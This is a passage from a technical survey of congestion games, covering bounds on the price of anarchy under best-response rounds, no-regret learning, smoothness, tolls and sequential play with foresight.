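If players already occupy resources when the round begins, early movers respond to congestion that will soon be gone. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that one round starting from an arbitrary outcome leads to an outcome within a factor of order n of the optimum, and that no better guarantee is possible.

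The upper bound has a short proof when every latency is x. If resource e has zₑ users at the end of the round, the jth of them to move found at least j − 1 others who had already moved, so her delay on e was at least j just after her move. The players' costs just after moving therefore total at least Σₑ zₑ(zₑ + 1)/2, which is at least half the final social cost. Each of these costs is also at most what the player would have incurred by choosing her strategy in the optimum o. Since no resource can have a delay above n, the costs total at most n · Σₑ yₑ, where yₑ is the number of users of e in o, and this is at most nC(o). The final social cost is therefore at most 2n times the optimum.

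The game that shows the lower bound has two groups, A and B, with N players each. Every latency is x, and each player has three choices.

| Choice | Player i in group A | Player i in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Common | The common resource of group A | The common resource of group B |
| Own | Resource aᵢ | Resource bᵢ |
| Starting | All of b₁, …, b_N | All of a₁, …, a_N |

At the optimum, each player uses her own resource and the total delay is 2N. But at the start, each group occupies all the other group's private resources, so each of those resources has N users.

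The first player would have a delay of N + 1 on her own resource but only 1 on her group's common resource, so she takes the common one. Now suppose k players from group A and l from group B have done the same. The next player from group A would have a delay of k + 1 on the common resource and N − l + 1 on her own, so she prefers the common resource as long as k + l < N. The same holds for group B with k and l exchanged.

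So whatever the order of play, the first N − 1 movers each take one of the two common resources. At least one of these resources ends up with (N − 1)/2 or more users, and together they contribute at least (N − 1)²/2 to the total delay. The ratio of total delay to the optimum is therefore at least about N/4, which is an eighth of the number of players. If all of group A moves first, the ratio is about N/2.

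By the end of the round the private resources are almost free, but the players on the common resources have already moved. A second round would remove nearly all the inefficiency in this game. In other games the inefficiency lasts longer. Christodoulou and colleagues show that for any fixed number of rounds, in a fixed order of play, the worst ratio still grows as a power of n.

### Repeated rounds

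Each further round reduces the worst-case ratio to roughly its square root. Fanelli and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and the proof is simpler if every player moves exactly once per round.

Let zₑ be the load on resource e at the start of a round and z′ₑ the load at the end, with social costs C and C′. Again take every latency to be x. As in the proof of the 2n bound, the players' costs just after moving total at least C′/2. When a player moves, everybody on a given resource either has not moved yet or has already made her move for the round. The first kind number at most zₑ and the second at most z′ₑ. Since each player could make her optimal choice,

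C′/2 ≤ Σₑ yₑ(zₑ + z′ₑ + 1).

Write c and c′ for C and C′ divided by the optimum. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to both products of loads gives

c′/2 ≤ √c + √c′ + 1.

Since √c′ is at most c′/4 + 1, it follows that

c′ ≤ 4√c + 8.

With n players, the ratio is at most 2n after the first round, so after k rounds it is at most of order n^{1/2^{k−1}}. About log log n rounds bring it down to a constant. With a million players, this calculation bounds the ratio by 2,000,000 after one round, 5,665 after two, 309 after three, 78 after four and 43 after five. The bound then levels off at about 30, well above 5/2, because the estimates are crude.

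Later play cannot undo much of this progress. With affine latencies, the total delay is always between one and two times the potential. Since the potential never rises, the total delay can at most double from any point on.

Fanelli, Flammini and Moscardelli (2012), in *The speed of Convergence in Congestion Games under Best Response Dynamics*, prove that order n log log n best responses are sufficient, and that in the worst case they are necessary even if each player uses a single resource. Because log log n grows so slowly, a few rounds are enough for any realistic number of players. Reaching an equilibrium of the same game may take exponentially many best responses.

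### When some players move more often

The square-root argument assumes that a player who has moved stays put for the rest of the round. A player with several turns can leave one resource and congest another, harming different players each time.

Fanelli and colleagues divide play into stretches of at most T moves, in which each player moves at least once and at most β times. They prove that after T⌈log log n⌉ moves the ratio is at most of order β. For every ε > 0, they also construct games in which the ratio stays at least of order β^{1−ε} for exponentially many moves, so the upper bound is nearly the best possible.

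An earlier construction in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games* (Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues) shows how this can happen. Most players are on slow resources, and each has an alternative that would cut her delay by a factor of order √n if it were empty. About √n other players move together between these alternatives. Whenever a slow player gets her turn, this group is on her alternative, so she stays where she is. The group then moves to another slow player's alternative.

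Every move by the crowd has to be a best response, so the game needs additional players whose moves make the crowd's next stop attractive at the right time. The slow players act as a binary counter that runs down from 2ⁿ − 1, which keeps the process going for exponentially many steps. The total delay stays on the order of √n/log n times the optimum throughout, even though no player waits long for a turn.

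A few players who move often can keep play far from the optimum. Fanelli and colleagues describe a game in which about n^{1/4} players move √n times per round and everyone else moves once. The ratio stays at order n^{1/4}/log n for exponentially many moves. These examples depend on a carefully chosen order of play. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta had shown that if the next player is chosen at random, play comes within a constant factor of the optimum in expected polynomial time.

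Fairness is unnecessary in symmetric games, where all players have the same choices. As in the equilibrium bound for these games, a player who moves pays at most the average cost of the n optimal choices. If the current loads are xₑ, that average is

(1/n) · Σₑ yₑ(xₑ + 1).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum is at most √(C(x)C(o)) + C(o), where C(x) is the current social cost. C(x) is at most twice the social cost at the start of the stretch, however often players have moved. Summing over each player's last move gives c′ ≤ 2√2 · √c + 2. The ratio again falls to a constant in about log log n stretches, provided every player moves at least once in each. Players can crowd one player's favourite resource, but they cannot crowd all n optimal choices at once without incurring a high total delay themselves.

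### Moving only for a sizeable gain

In the exponentially long sequences, most moves reduce the player's delay by only a tiny fraction. If players ignore such small reductions, the total delay comes close to the equilibrium bound in polynomially many steps.

For any outcome s, let D be the sum of what each player could save by making a best response while the others stay put. At an equilibrium D is zero. Repeating the 5/2 proof with these savings included gives

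C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(o) + (3/2)D.

If D is at most 1% of the total delay, for example, the ratio is at most about 2.54. An outcome can therefore nearly satisfy the equilibrium bound without being an equilibrium.

Suppose D is more than a fraction δ of the total delay. Some player can then save more than δC(s)/n, which is at least δΦ(s)/n. If the player with the largest saving always moves next, each move from such a state lowers the potential by at least a fraction δ/n. There can be only about (n/δ) · log(Φ₀/Φ*) such moves, where Φ₀ is the initial potential and Φ* the smallest possible one. The logarithm keeps the number of moves polynomial even if the latencies differ greatly in size.

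Awerbuch and colleagues show that the ratio comes as close as desired to 5/2 in polynomially many steps, or to 2.618 if players have different weights, even if nobody picks out the player with the largest saving. It is enough that everyone gets a turn at least once in every T steps and that players move only when they can cut their own delay by more than a small fixed percentage. Some players with short delays may still be able to cut them by a large percentage, so the outcome need not be an approximate equilibrium, and the result does not conflict with the hardness of finding one.

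In symmetric games, the same restraint also leads to an approximate equilibrium. Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, prove this for all latencies that grow by at most a fixed factor when one more user joins, which includes affine latencies. The result also holds when players have different thresholds for moving. The bound on how often a player will want to move depends on her own threshold, so players with low thresholds cannot keep forcing those with high thresholds to change their choices.

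## Do the bounds hold for players who learn from repeated play?

The bounds hold for affine latencies if no player's long-run average delay exceeds that of her best fixed choice. The average total delay is then at most 5/2 times the optimum in atomic games and 4/3 times in nonatomic games, even if play never converges. Players may all move at once and don't have to best-respond to the current choices. But players who react too strongly to recent delays can do worse on average than their best fixed choice, and in nonatomic games their average delay can then exceed the bound.

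### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose the same players play one congestion game T times, and let sᵗ be the outcome of round t. A player's regret is her average cost minus what she would have paid on average with the best single choice, picked in hindsight:

Rᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − min (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ), where the minimum is over her choices s′ᵢ.

A way of playing is no-regret learning if Rᵢ falls to zero or below as T grows. The comparison is myopic because it holds the other players' choices fixed, even though they might have reacted if player i had chosen differently. It also assumes that one round's choices do not affect the next round's delays.

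Simple rules achieve no regret. In the multiplicative weights method, a player gives each option a weight and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round she multiplies every weight by e^{−ηd}, where d is the delay she would have had with that option and η is the step size. If she has m options and no delay exceeds M, her expected regret is at most

ln m/(ηT) + ηM²/8,

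whatever the others do. The best step size is proportional to 1/√T and gives a bound of M√(ln m/(2T)). With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 1% of the largest possible delay. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, trace such methods to work by Hannan in the 1950s. They note that later versions can handle exponentially many options, such as the routes through a large network, if the player can compute a best response. Low regret is therefore within practical reach in games where best responses may take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium.

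To see where no-regret play leads, pick one of the T rounds at random and let s be its outcome. Player i's expected cost is then her average cost over the T rounds, and E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] is the average she would have had by always choosing s′ᵢ. If nobody has regret,

E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed choice s′ᵢ.

A distribution over outcomes with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If regret is at most ε, the inequalities hold up to ε, so the record of no-regret play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria as regret goes to zero. It need not approach any single equilibrium, and the outcomes can keep changing.

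This set contains all the more familiar equilibria. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently. In a correlated equilibrium, players may receive instructions linked by a common signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by disobeying her instruction after seeing it. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player gains by committing to a fixed choice before seeing her instruction. Every pure equilibrium is a mixed one, every mixed equilibrium is correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated.

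### Smoothness

Equilibrium matters at only one point in the 5/2 proof, where players do not gain by switching to their optimal choices. The rest of the proof is an inequality about loads, which Roughgarden turned into a general condition in 2009. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ < 1, if every two outcomes s and o satisfy

Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(o) + μC(s).

The left side sums the cost each player would have if she alone switched from s to her choice in o. If s is a pure Nash equilibrium and o is the optimum, this sum is at least C(s), so C(s) ≤ λC(o) + μC(s), and the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

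Affine atomic games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth because the load inequality in the 5/2 proof shows that the left side is at most (5/3)C(o) + (1/3)C(s) for any two outcomes.

Now let s be a random outcome drawn from a coarse correlated equilibrium. Then

E[C(s)] = Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λC(o) + μE[C(s)],

and so E[C(s)] is at most 5/2 times the optimum. ∎

The first inequality compares each player's cost with the cost of a single choice, oᵢ, which does not depend on the random outcome. The player could have committed to oᵢ in advance, so the weak condition of a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough. The same proof covers mixed and correlated equilibria.

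After finitely many rounds, players may still have some regret. Keeping it in the calculation gives

average social cost ≤ (5/2)C(o) + (3/2) Σᵢ Rᵢ.

This bound has the same form as the one for outcomes in which players could still save a little by switching to a best response. For nonatomic games, the inequality in the 4/3 proof also holds for any two flows, with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the average total delay of no-regret drivers is at most 4/3 times the optimum.

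### The price of total anarchy

Blum and colleagues had studied no-regret players before Roughgarden formulated smoothness. They defined the price of total anarchy as the largest ratio of average social cost to the optimum when all players minimise regret. It is never below the price of anarchy, because players at an equilibrium have no regret. They proved that the two are equal in atomic games with linear or polynomial latencies. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already extended the 5/2 bound to correlated equilibria in 2005.

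The price of anarchy and the price of total anarchy can differ when the social cost is not the sum of the players' costs. Blum and colleagues study the case where the social cost is the load on the busiest of n parallel links. They show that the price of total anarchy is 3/2 for two links, the same as the price of anarchy, but at least of order √n in general. By comparison, the worst mixed equilibrium on n identical links with n equal players has a ratio of only about log n/log log n.

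A game with 100 players and 100 links of latency x shows how this can happen. In every round, ten random players share one random link, and the other 90 have a link each. A player's average delay is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If she always used the same link, she would find 0.99 other players there on average and have a delay of 1.99. No player has regret, but ten of them have a delay of 10 in every round when everyone could have a delay of 1. The total delay is 190 and the optimum is 100, so the ratio is 1.9, well within the 5/2 bound.

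### Exact bounds by linear programming

For affine atomic games, the smoothness bound of 5/2 is tight, because a three-player game in which every player delays the others has a pure equilibrium with 5/2 times the optimal total delay. Pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria therefore all have the same worst-case ratio.

Tolls can make the smoothness bound too high. Suppose each player pays a toll equal to her delay. Her costs double but her preferences stay the same, so the worst ratio of total delay to the optimum is still 5/2. But the left side of the smoothness condition doubles too, so the best bound it can give is 22/3, or about 7.3. If players receive rebates instead, their costs may add up to less than the social cost, and the smoothness argument no longer applies.

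Chandan and colleagues repair the condition. Let Jᵢ be what player i pays, including any toll or rebate, and require

Σᵢ Jᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Jᵢ(s) + C(s) ≤ λC(o) + μC(s).

At an equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so C(s) is at most the left side and the bound is again λ/(1 − μ). Without tolls or rebates, the condition is the same as the original one.

A linear program finds the best constants. Its unknowns are ν = 1/λ and ρ = (1 − μ)/λ, and it maximises ρ because the price of anarchy is 1/ρ. Consider a resource with load z in the equilibrium and y in the optimum, and let w be the number of players who use it in both. If each user pays c(x) when the load is x, the program requires

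y · ℓ(y) − ρz · ℓ(z) + ν[(z − w) · c(z) − (y − w) · c(z + 1)] ≥ 0.

The square brackets contain the total latency that players who would leave the resource now experience, minus the total latency that players who would join it would experience if each switched alone. There is one condition for each basic latency function and each relevant combination of loads. The number of conditions grows only with the square of the number of players, so a computer can solve the program quickly.

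Two of the conditions typically hold with equality at the solution. The loads in those conditions define a worst-case game on two circles of resources, like the h's and g's in the three-player game. Chandan and colleagues use this game to prove that the result is exact for every number of players. Counting the overlap w is essential in small games. If both players of a two-player game use a resource in the equilibrium, a player who uses it in the optimum is already using it and would add no load. The program correctly gives 2 for two-player games, while an earlier program by Bilò that leaves out the overlap gives 2.5.

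For polynomial latencies of degree up to 5, games with five players reach the worst ratio possible for any number of players. The program also handles more specific latencies, such as T(1 + 0.15(x/K)⁴), the Bureau of Public Roads formula that traffic engineers often use. Here T is the travel time on an empty road and K is the road's capacity. With 50 drivers and capacities from 1 to 50, the exact price of anarchy is about 36.1, compared with 267.6 for general polynomials of degree 4.

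Tolls that charge each player for the delay she causes others make selfish routing optimal when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. In affine atomic games with 100 players, Chandan and colleagues find that these tolls raise the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3. The best tolls that depend only on a resource's own latency function and load lower it to 2.012, and the best constant tolls lower it to 2.15. All these values also hold for coarse correlated equilibria, and therefore for no-regret learners.

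### No regret about a pointless choice

Piliouras and colleagues object that coarse correlated equilibria include behaviour that no sensible player would adopt. In their example, two players each choose between two roads with latency x. Either player may also add a useless resource with a constant delay, say 0.1, to her route. Adding it is strictly dominated, meaning that it increases her delay whatever the other player does.

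Suppose a coin toss sends the players to different roads and both always add the useless resource, so each has a delay of 1.1. A player who always took the first road without the useless resource would share it half the time and have an average delay of 1.5. Neither player has regret, although each could save 0.1 in every round by dropping the useless resource. Regret omits this saving because it is measured only against fixed choices, not against the same sequence of roads without the useless resource.

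A correlated equilibrium rules this out, since a player who has seen her instruction would drop the useless resource from it. Players reach correlated equilibria on average if they have no swap regret, meaning they could not have gained by replacing every use of one choice with another.

Piliouras and colleagues also construct no-regret algorithms that make dominated choices in every round. The players follow a fixed schedule, and each switches to a standard learning method if the delays she observes depart from it. Such an algorithm has no regret against any opponents, but its designer has to write the wasteful schedule into it beforehand. Under multiplicative weights, the probability of choosing a road with the extra delay would fall toward zero, because after each round its weight shrinks by a factor of e^{−0.1η} relative to that of an otherwise identical road without the delay.

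The example does not violate the 5/2 bound either, because the total delay is 2.2 and the optimum is 2. A guarantee that covers even foolish players is stronger than one that excludes them. The objection is stronger against treating a total delay within the bound as evidence of reasonable play. If ten players all choose the same road out of two identical ones with latency x, the total delay is twice the optimum. Each player has a delay of 10, although she could have guaranteed herself an expected delay of 5.5 by choosing her road with a coin toss. The outcome is therefore not a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though its total delay is within the bound.

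### Learning in steps that are too large

A more serious difficulty arises for drivers who respond strongly to recent delays. Piliouras and colleagues study a nonatomic game in which one unit of traffic chooses between two roads, both with latency xᵖ. All drivers use multiplicative weights with the same fixed step size η. If a share x of the traffic takes the first road today, the share tomorrow is

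x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(η[xᵖ − (1 − x)ᵖ])).

The even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum. If η is below 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, traffic that starts near the even split converges to it. Above that threshold, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle in which the share on the first road alternates between σ and 1 − σ. As η grows, σ approaches zero, so nearly all drivers take one road one day and the other the next. The average total delay then approaches 1, compared with an optimum of (1/2)ᵖ, so the ratio approaches 2ᵖ. For cubic latencies the limit is 8, whereas the worst equilibrium in any nonatomic game with such latencies has a ratio of 1.896.

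With latency x and η = 5.5, about 90% of drivers take one road each day and the rest take the other. The average delay per driver is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 1.64 times the optimal 0.5. Each road's delay averages 0.5 over time, as at equilibrium, but the average driver waits longer because most drivers take the slower road each day.

When the two roads differ, large steps can also make traffic Li–Yorke chaotic. From uncountably many starting points, the paths of traffic repeatedly approach one another and move apart without settling into a cycle. Piliouras and colleagues show this for gradient descent, another standard learning method. The factor of 2ᵖ, however, comes from the regular two-day cycle on identical roads.

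This does not contradict the theorem about no-regret players, because drivers in the cycle have regret. A driver who always stayed on one road would have an average delay of 0.5 instead of 0.82. In general, her regret is

(1/2 − σ) · ((1 − σ)ᵖ − σᵖ),

which is positive and does not shrink over time. The ratio of 1.64 is itself proof of regret, since no-regret drivers cannot exceed 4/3 with affine latencies.

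The two results make different assumptions about the step size η. The regret bound for multiplicative weights contains the term ηM²/8, which goes to zero only if η shrinks as the number of rounds grows. With M = 1 and η fixed at 5.5, the bound allows a regret of about 0.69 per round indefinitely, which is more than the regret of 0.32 per round in the cycle. If the fixed step is small, the remaining regret is also small.

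Piliouras and colleagues argue that real drivers are unlikely to take such small steps. If N drivers respond to a delay of xᵖ, where x is now the number of drivers on the road, the threshold for η falls to 2ᵖ⁺¹/(pNᵖ). For 100 drivers and quadratic latencies, it is 0.0004. Chaos persists even when groups of drivers learn at different rates. Drivers would have to know N and p to set their steps correctly, though some learning methods avoid this by adjusting the steps to the delays already observed. But small steps can require many rounds. In a network with m routes, the number needed for a small relative error can grow like m²ᵖ, which is 100 million for ten routes and latencies of degree 4.

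As η grows without limit, the learning rule becomes one in which all drivers simultaneously make a best response to yesterday's traffic. When players make best responses one at a time, every improving move lowers the potential. Simultaneous moves need not lower it, and in this game they can send nearly all the traffic back and forth between the same two roads.

### Commuters who learn at different speeds

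A bound on average total delay also doesn't show how the delay is divided among players. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 commuters travelling to one destination, half from each of two origins. Each commuter uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to estimate how good each route is. After each trip, she moves her estimate towards the latest result by a fraction called the learning rate. She usually takes the route that looks best but sometimes picks one at random, less often as time goes on. Q-learning does not guarantee vanishing regret in general, so the smoothness bound does not automatically apply.

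The simulations use a two-origin version of Braess's network and a simplified Amsterdam metro. On the metro, travel time on each link rises with crowding and doubles when the link is full. The table gives the equilibrium values before any learning.

| Network | Total cost at equilibrium | Optimal total cost | Gap in average cost between origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braess, without the free link | 300 | 300 | 0 |
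| Braess, with the free link | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Metro before the North–South line | 9,700 | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| Metro with the North–South line | 7,349 | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| Metro with a further West–Amstel line | 6,648 | 6,648 | 4.52 |

Michailidis and colleagues ran each simulation for 10,000 steps and repeated it 40 times. In the runs that compared the two origins, they kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and varied the ratio between the groups from 5:1 to 1:5. At each step, they divided the expected social cost by the optimum, a ratio they call the price of learning.

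When players on Braess's network learn at equal rates, total cost settles between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither origin has a lasting advantage. When one group learns faster, total cost is about the same, but the fast learners keep a shorter average travel time. This gap in travel time appears after the free link opens and is widest when the learning rates differ most.

The North–South line lowers the metro's total equilibrium cost by 24% and halves the gap between the origins. In the simulations with this line, total cost eventually reaches the optimum for every ratio of learning rates, though at the most unequal ratios it stays well above the optimum for thousands of steps. But if commuters from the East learn faster, those from the West end up with longer travel times than at equilibrium. Travel times from the East are shorter by the same amount, since the groups are equally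 large and the total is the same. After the West–Amstel line opens, total cost stays above the optimum for some ratios.

Michailidis and colleagues treat a high learning rate as a stand-in for money, time and access to information, citing evidence that wealthier people explore more. In the simulations, however, all commuters explore equally, and the learning rate only sets how much weight they give to their latest trip. The results therefore show how unequal reaction speeds can affect outcomes on these two networks, but are weaker evidence about rich and poor commuters. The proposed remedies, such as real-time travel information and opening new lines in phases, would help slow learners whatever the reason they are slow.

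## Does looking ahead improve on myopic play?

Foresight improves the worst case for two or three players but makes it worse for larger groups. Suppose players in a game with affine latencies move in turn, and each correctly predicts all later moves. Total delay is then at most 3/2 times the optimum for two players and about 2.13 times for three, compared with 2 and 5/2 at equilibrium. With four players the worst ratio is about 2.65, and for n players it grows at least in proportion to √n. Much of the harm depends on how players break ties, but foresight can also do harm without them.

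### Why 5/2 is the usual yardstick

Researchers who propose another model of play usually compare it with the equilibrium bound of 5/2. That bound is exact, so if the new model has a different exact value, the difference is due to the model and not to a loose estimate. The bound is the same for any number of players from three upwards, so a ratio that grows with the number of players must eventually exceed it. Equilibrium players judge each option as if nobody would react, so the bound shows how well players do without foresight.

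A fair comparison uses the same class of games, the same social cost and the same worst-case convention. The figure of 5/2 is for the worst equilibrium, so a bound for players who move in turn has to hold for the worst order of play and the worst way of resolving ties. Otherwise, an improvement that came from a favorable order would be attributed to foresight.

Moving only once also matters, since greedy players who do so can reach a ratio of 4.24. Foresight here means predicting how other players will react, rather than patiently waiting for a queue to shorten.

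### The sequential price of anarchy

In many applications, players cannot all choose at once. *The Curse of Simultaneity* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) therefore proposed studying games in which players move one at a time, once each, and see all earlier choices. The delays depend on the final loads.

A strategy in such a game specifies a choice for every possible history of earlier moves. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best response to the others' from every history onwards, including histories that never occur. The resulting choices are a subgame-perfect outcome. The sequential price of anarchy is the largest ratio of the social cost of a subgame-perfect outcome to the optimal social cost, over all games in a class, all orders of play and all subgame-perfect equilibria.

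Having players move in turn was meant to remove bad equilibria that persist only because no player gains by changing course alone. It does so in the two-driver game whose price of anarchy is 2, where each driver can take her own road or a detour over the other driver's road and a side road. If driver 1 moves first and takes her own road, driver 2 faces a delay of 1 on her own road and 3 on the detour, so she also takes her own road. Driver 1 then has a delay of 1, while the detour would give her at least 2. The only subgame-perfect outcome is therefore the optimum. Foresight also leads to the optimum in the three-player game whose price of anarchy is 5/2.

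Paes Leme and colleagues found large improvements in other kinds of games. For example, when a machine's users split its cost equally, the worst ratio falls from n to order log n. But Correa and colleagues note that Bilò and co-authors later found such improvements only in games without ties.

### Two players

Backward induction finds a subgame-perfect outcome by working out the last player's best reply to every history, then the previous player's best choice given those replies, and so on back to the first player. The following game comes from *The sequential price of anarchy for affine congestion games with few players* (de Jong and Uetz, 2019). Player 1 chooses between a left road and a middle road, both with latency x. Player 2 then chooses between the middle road and a right road with latency 2x.

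| Player 1's road | Player 2's delay on the middle road | Player 2's delay on the right road | Player 2's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 2 | Middle |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | Either |

Suppose player 2 would break the tie by taking the right road. Player 1 then has a delay of 1 whichever road she chooses. If she chooses the middle road, the total delay is 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 2 at the optimum. Player 1 predicts the reply correctly but has no reason to avoid the extra delay, because it falls on player 2. If the middle road has latency 0.99x and the right road 1.97x, both players strictly prefer these choices, and the ratio of the total delay to the optimum is still about 1.49.

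No two-player game has a ratio above 3/2. Let v(p) be the delay of a player who chooses p when the other player uses none of the same resources. Let w(p, q) be the delay that players choosing p and q each add to the other, which is the sum of the coefficients aₑ over the resources they share. Since no bₑ is negative, w(p, q) is at most v(p) and at most v(q).

Let s be the subgame-perfect outcome, o the optimum, and r the reply that player 2 plans to make if player 1 chooses o₁. Player 1 could have chosen o₁, so

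C₁(s) ≤ v(o₁) + w(o₁, r).

Player 2 could have answered s₁ with r, so C₂(s) ≤ v(r) + w(s₁, r). The last term is at most v(r). It is also at most v(s₁), and therefore at most C₁(s). This gives two bounds:

C₂(s) ≤ 2v(r) and C₂(s) ≤ v(r) + v(o₁) + w(o₁, r).

Adding both of them to twice the bound on C₁(s) gives

2C(s) ≤ 3v(o₁) + 3[v(r) + w(o₁, r)].

The square brackets contain player 2's delay when she answers o₁ with r. Since r is her best reply, this is at most v(o₂) + w(o₁, o₂), her delay at the optimum. Hence 2C(s) ≤ 3C(o). ∎

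Two greedy players can still reach a ratio of 2. If player 2 could use only the middle road, a greedy player 1 might take it too, and both would have a delay of 2. With foresight, player 1 would take the left road.

*Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* shows that foresight also helps two players of different weights, lowering the worst ratio from about 2.04 to 1.5 when the social cost multiplies each player's delay by her weight. The improvement shrinks as the difference between the weights grows.

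### Blocking the other driver

Correa and colleagues prove that the sequential price of anarchy is 7/5 for two drivers with the same origin and destination, compared with 8/5 at equilibrium. Their worst case shows that drivers who look ahead can still waste time in a particular game.

Both drivers travel from s to t. They can take a direct road with latency 4x or go through a junction a. Two roads lead from s to a, a fast one with latency x and a slow one with latency 2x. From a, a driver can reach t by either of two narrow roads, each with latency x. A link with zero latency from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second lets a driver take both.

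A myopic first driver takes the fast road and one narrow road, for a delay of 2. The second driver then takes the other narrow road. If she also uses the fast road, each driver has a delay of 2 + 1 = 3 and the total is 6.

A driver who looks ahead can instead take the fast road and both narrow roads. Every route through a would then give the second driver a delay of at least 4, so she does no worse by taking the direct road, where her delay is 4. The first driver's delay is 3, the same as when the two share the fast road, but the total is now 3 + 4 = 7. At the optimum, each driver has a narrow road to herself and only one of them uses the fast road, for a total of 2 + 3 = 5.

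The first driver uses the extra narrow road only to keep the second driver away. Once the second driver is on the direct road, the first would save 1 by dropping the narrow road, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

Small changes to the latencies turn the ties that matter into strict preferences. Suppose the slow road has latency 2.01x, the route that uses only the first narrow road has an extra link after it, and the route that uses only the second has an extra link before it, each with latency 0.01x. Blocking is now the first driver's only best choice, and the total is still 7. Every Nash equilibrium of this game has a total of 6.02, and so does greedy play. Foresight lowers the worst ratio for this class of games, but in this game it gives a worse result than any Nash equilibrium.

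### From three players to four

De Jong and Uetz found the sequential price of anarchy for three players by computer, after showing that only a few of each player's choices matter. Player 1 needs two choices, her optimal one and the one she makes in the subgame-perfect outcome. Player 2 needs three, her optimal choice and a reply to each of player 1's two choices. Player 3 needs seven, her optimal choice and a reply to each of the six possible histories.

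Apart from their latencies, resources differ only in which of these 12 choices include them, so there are at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 kinds of resource. A linear program sets their latencies to maximize the cost of the subgame-perfect outcome while keeping the optimal cost at 1. The maximum is 2 + 63/488, or about 2.13.

In an earlier version, *The sequential price of anarchy for atomic congestion games* (2014), de Jong and Uetz found that moving in turn makes the worst cases less bad. They conjectured that the ratio stays below 5/2 for any number of players. In *Sequential price of anarchy for atomic congestion games*, Kolev (2016) studied games with four to six players and disproved the conjecture by showing that the ratio can exceed 2.55 with four players.

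The full linear program for four players would need 43 choices for the last player and 2⁵⁵ − 1 kinds of resource. *Computing the Sequential Price of Anarchy of Affine Congestion Games* (van den Bosse, 2021) uses column generation to make it manageable, starting with few variables and adding others only when they can improve the solution. The sequential price of anarchy for four players is exactly 28,679,925/10,823,887, or about 2.65.

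| Players | Worst equilibrium | Worst subgame-perfect outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with the same choices | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.65 |
| Many (n) | 2.5 | At least order √n, at most n |

Adding players who each have a free resource of their own does not change the ratio, so it is above 5/2 for any game size of four or more players. A player can always make her optimal choice, and no resource can have more than n users, which gives the upper bound of n. The same argument gives the equilibrium bound of 2 for two players.

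### A plan that players enforce by free punishments

Correa and colleagues prove the lower bound of order √n with a network in which all drivers share one origin and one destination. The route has q stages, where q is a perfect square, and each stage has many parallel roads with latency x/q. Links with no delay let a driver use several roads of a stage in sequence. There are slightly more drivers than roads in each stage, so at the optimum almost every driver has one road to herself at each stage and a total delay of q · (1/q) = 1.

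In the bad outcome, most drivers follow a wasteful master plan. They move in groups of √q. The first driver in each group takes √q unused roads at every stage, and the others copy her. With q = 4, these drivers move in pairs, and each uses two roads at each of the four stages. Each of these roads has two users and a latency of 2/4, so each driver's delay is 8 · (2/4) = 4.

Suppose one driver takes a single unused road at each stage instead. The next 12 drivers punish her by joining her on that road, three at each stage. Each of her four roads then has four users and a latency of 1, so her total delay is 4 and she has gained nothing. Each punisher joins her at one stage and takes an unused road at the other three, so a punisher's total delay is 1 + 3 · (1/4) = 1.75.

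A driver cannot gain by leaving the punishing to others. If she refuses to punish, all later drivers play greedily. Since there are more drivers than roads, some have to share, and they break ties in favour of sharing with her. She then shares a road at every stage, so her delay is at least 4 · (2/4) = 2. Punishing delays her no more than refusing does, so the threat is credible and nobody leaves the plan.

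The last drivers have too few successors to punish them, so they play greedily and have short delays. As the number of drivers grows, these drivers become a negligible share of the total and the ratio approaches q. In the version that gives the √n bound, 6q² drivers reach a ratio of (q + 7)/8. For example, 1,536 drivers reach a ratio of about 2.9 when q = 16.

Correa and colleagues concede that the construction may seem unrealistic, since each driver has to know how many later drivers would break ties in situations that never arise. The game also has an optimal subgame-perfect outcome, and whether the drivers reach that outcome or the bad one depends only on how they break ties.

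### Looking only a few moves ahead

Players who can predict only a few moves fall between greedy play and perfect foresight. In *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead*, Groenland and Schäfer (2018) let players enter a game one at a time. Each player works out a subgame-perfect outcome for herself and the next k − 1 players, as if the game ended there, and takes the action that outcome assigns her. This is greedy play from an empty start when k = 1 and full foresight when k = n.

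One example has three resources: r and t with latency 2x, and s with latency 1.5x. Player 1 chooses r or s, player 2 chooses s or t, and player 3 must use t.

| Lookahead k | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | t | t | 9.5 |
| 2 | s | s | t | 8 |
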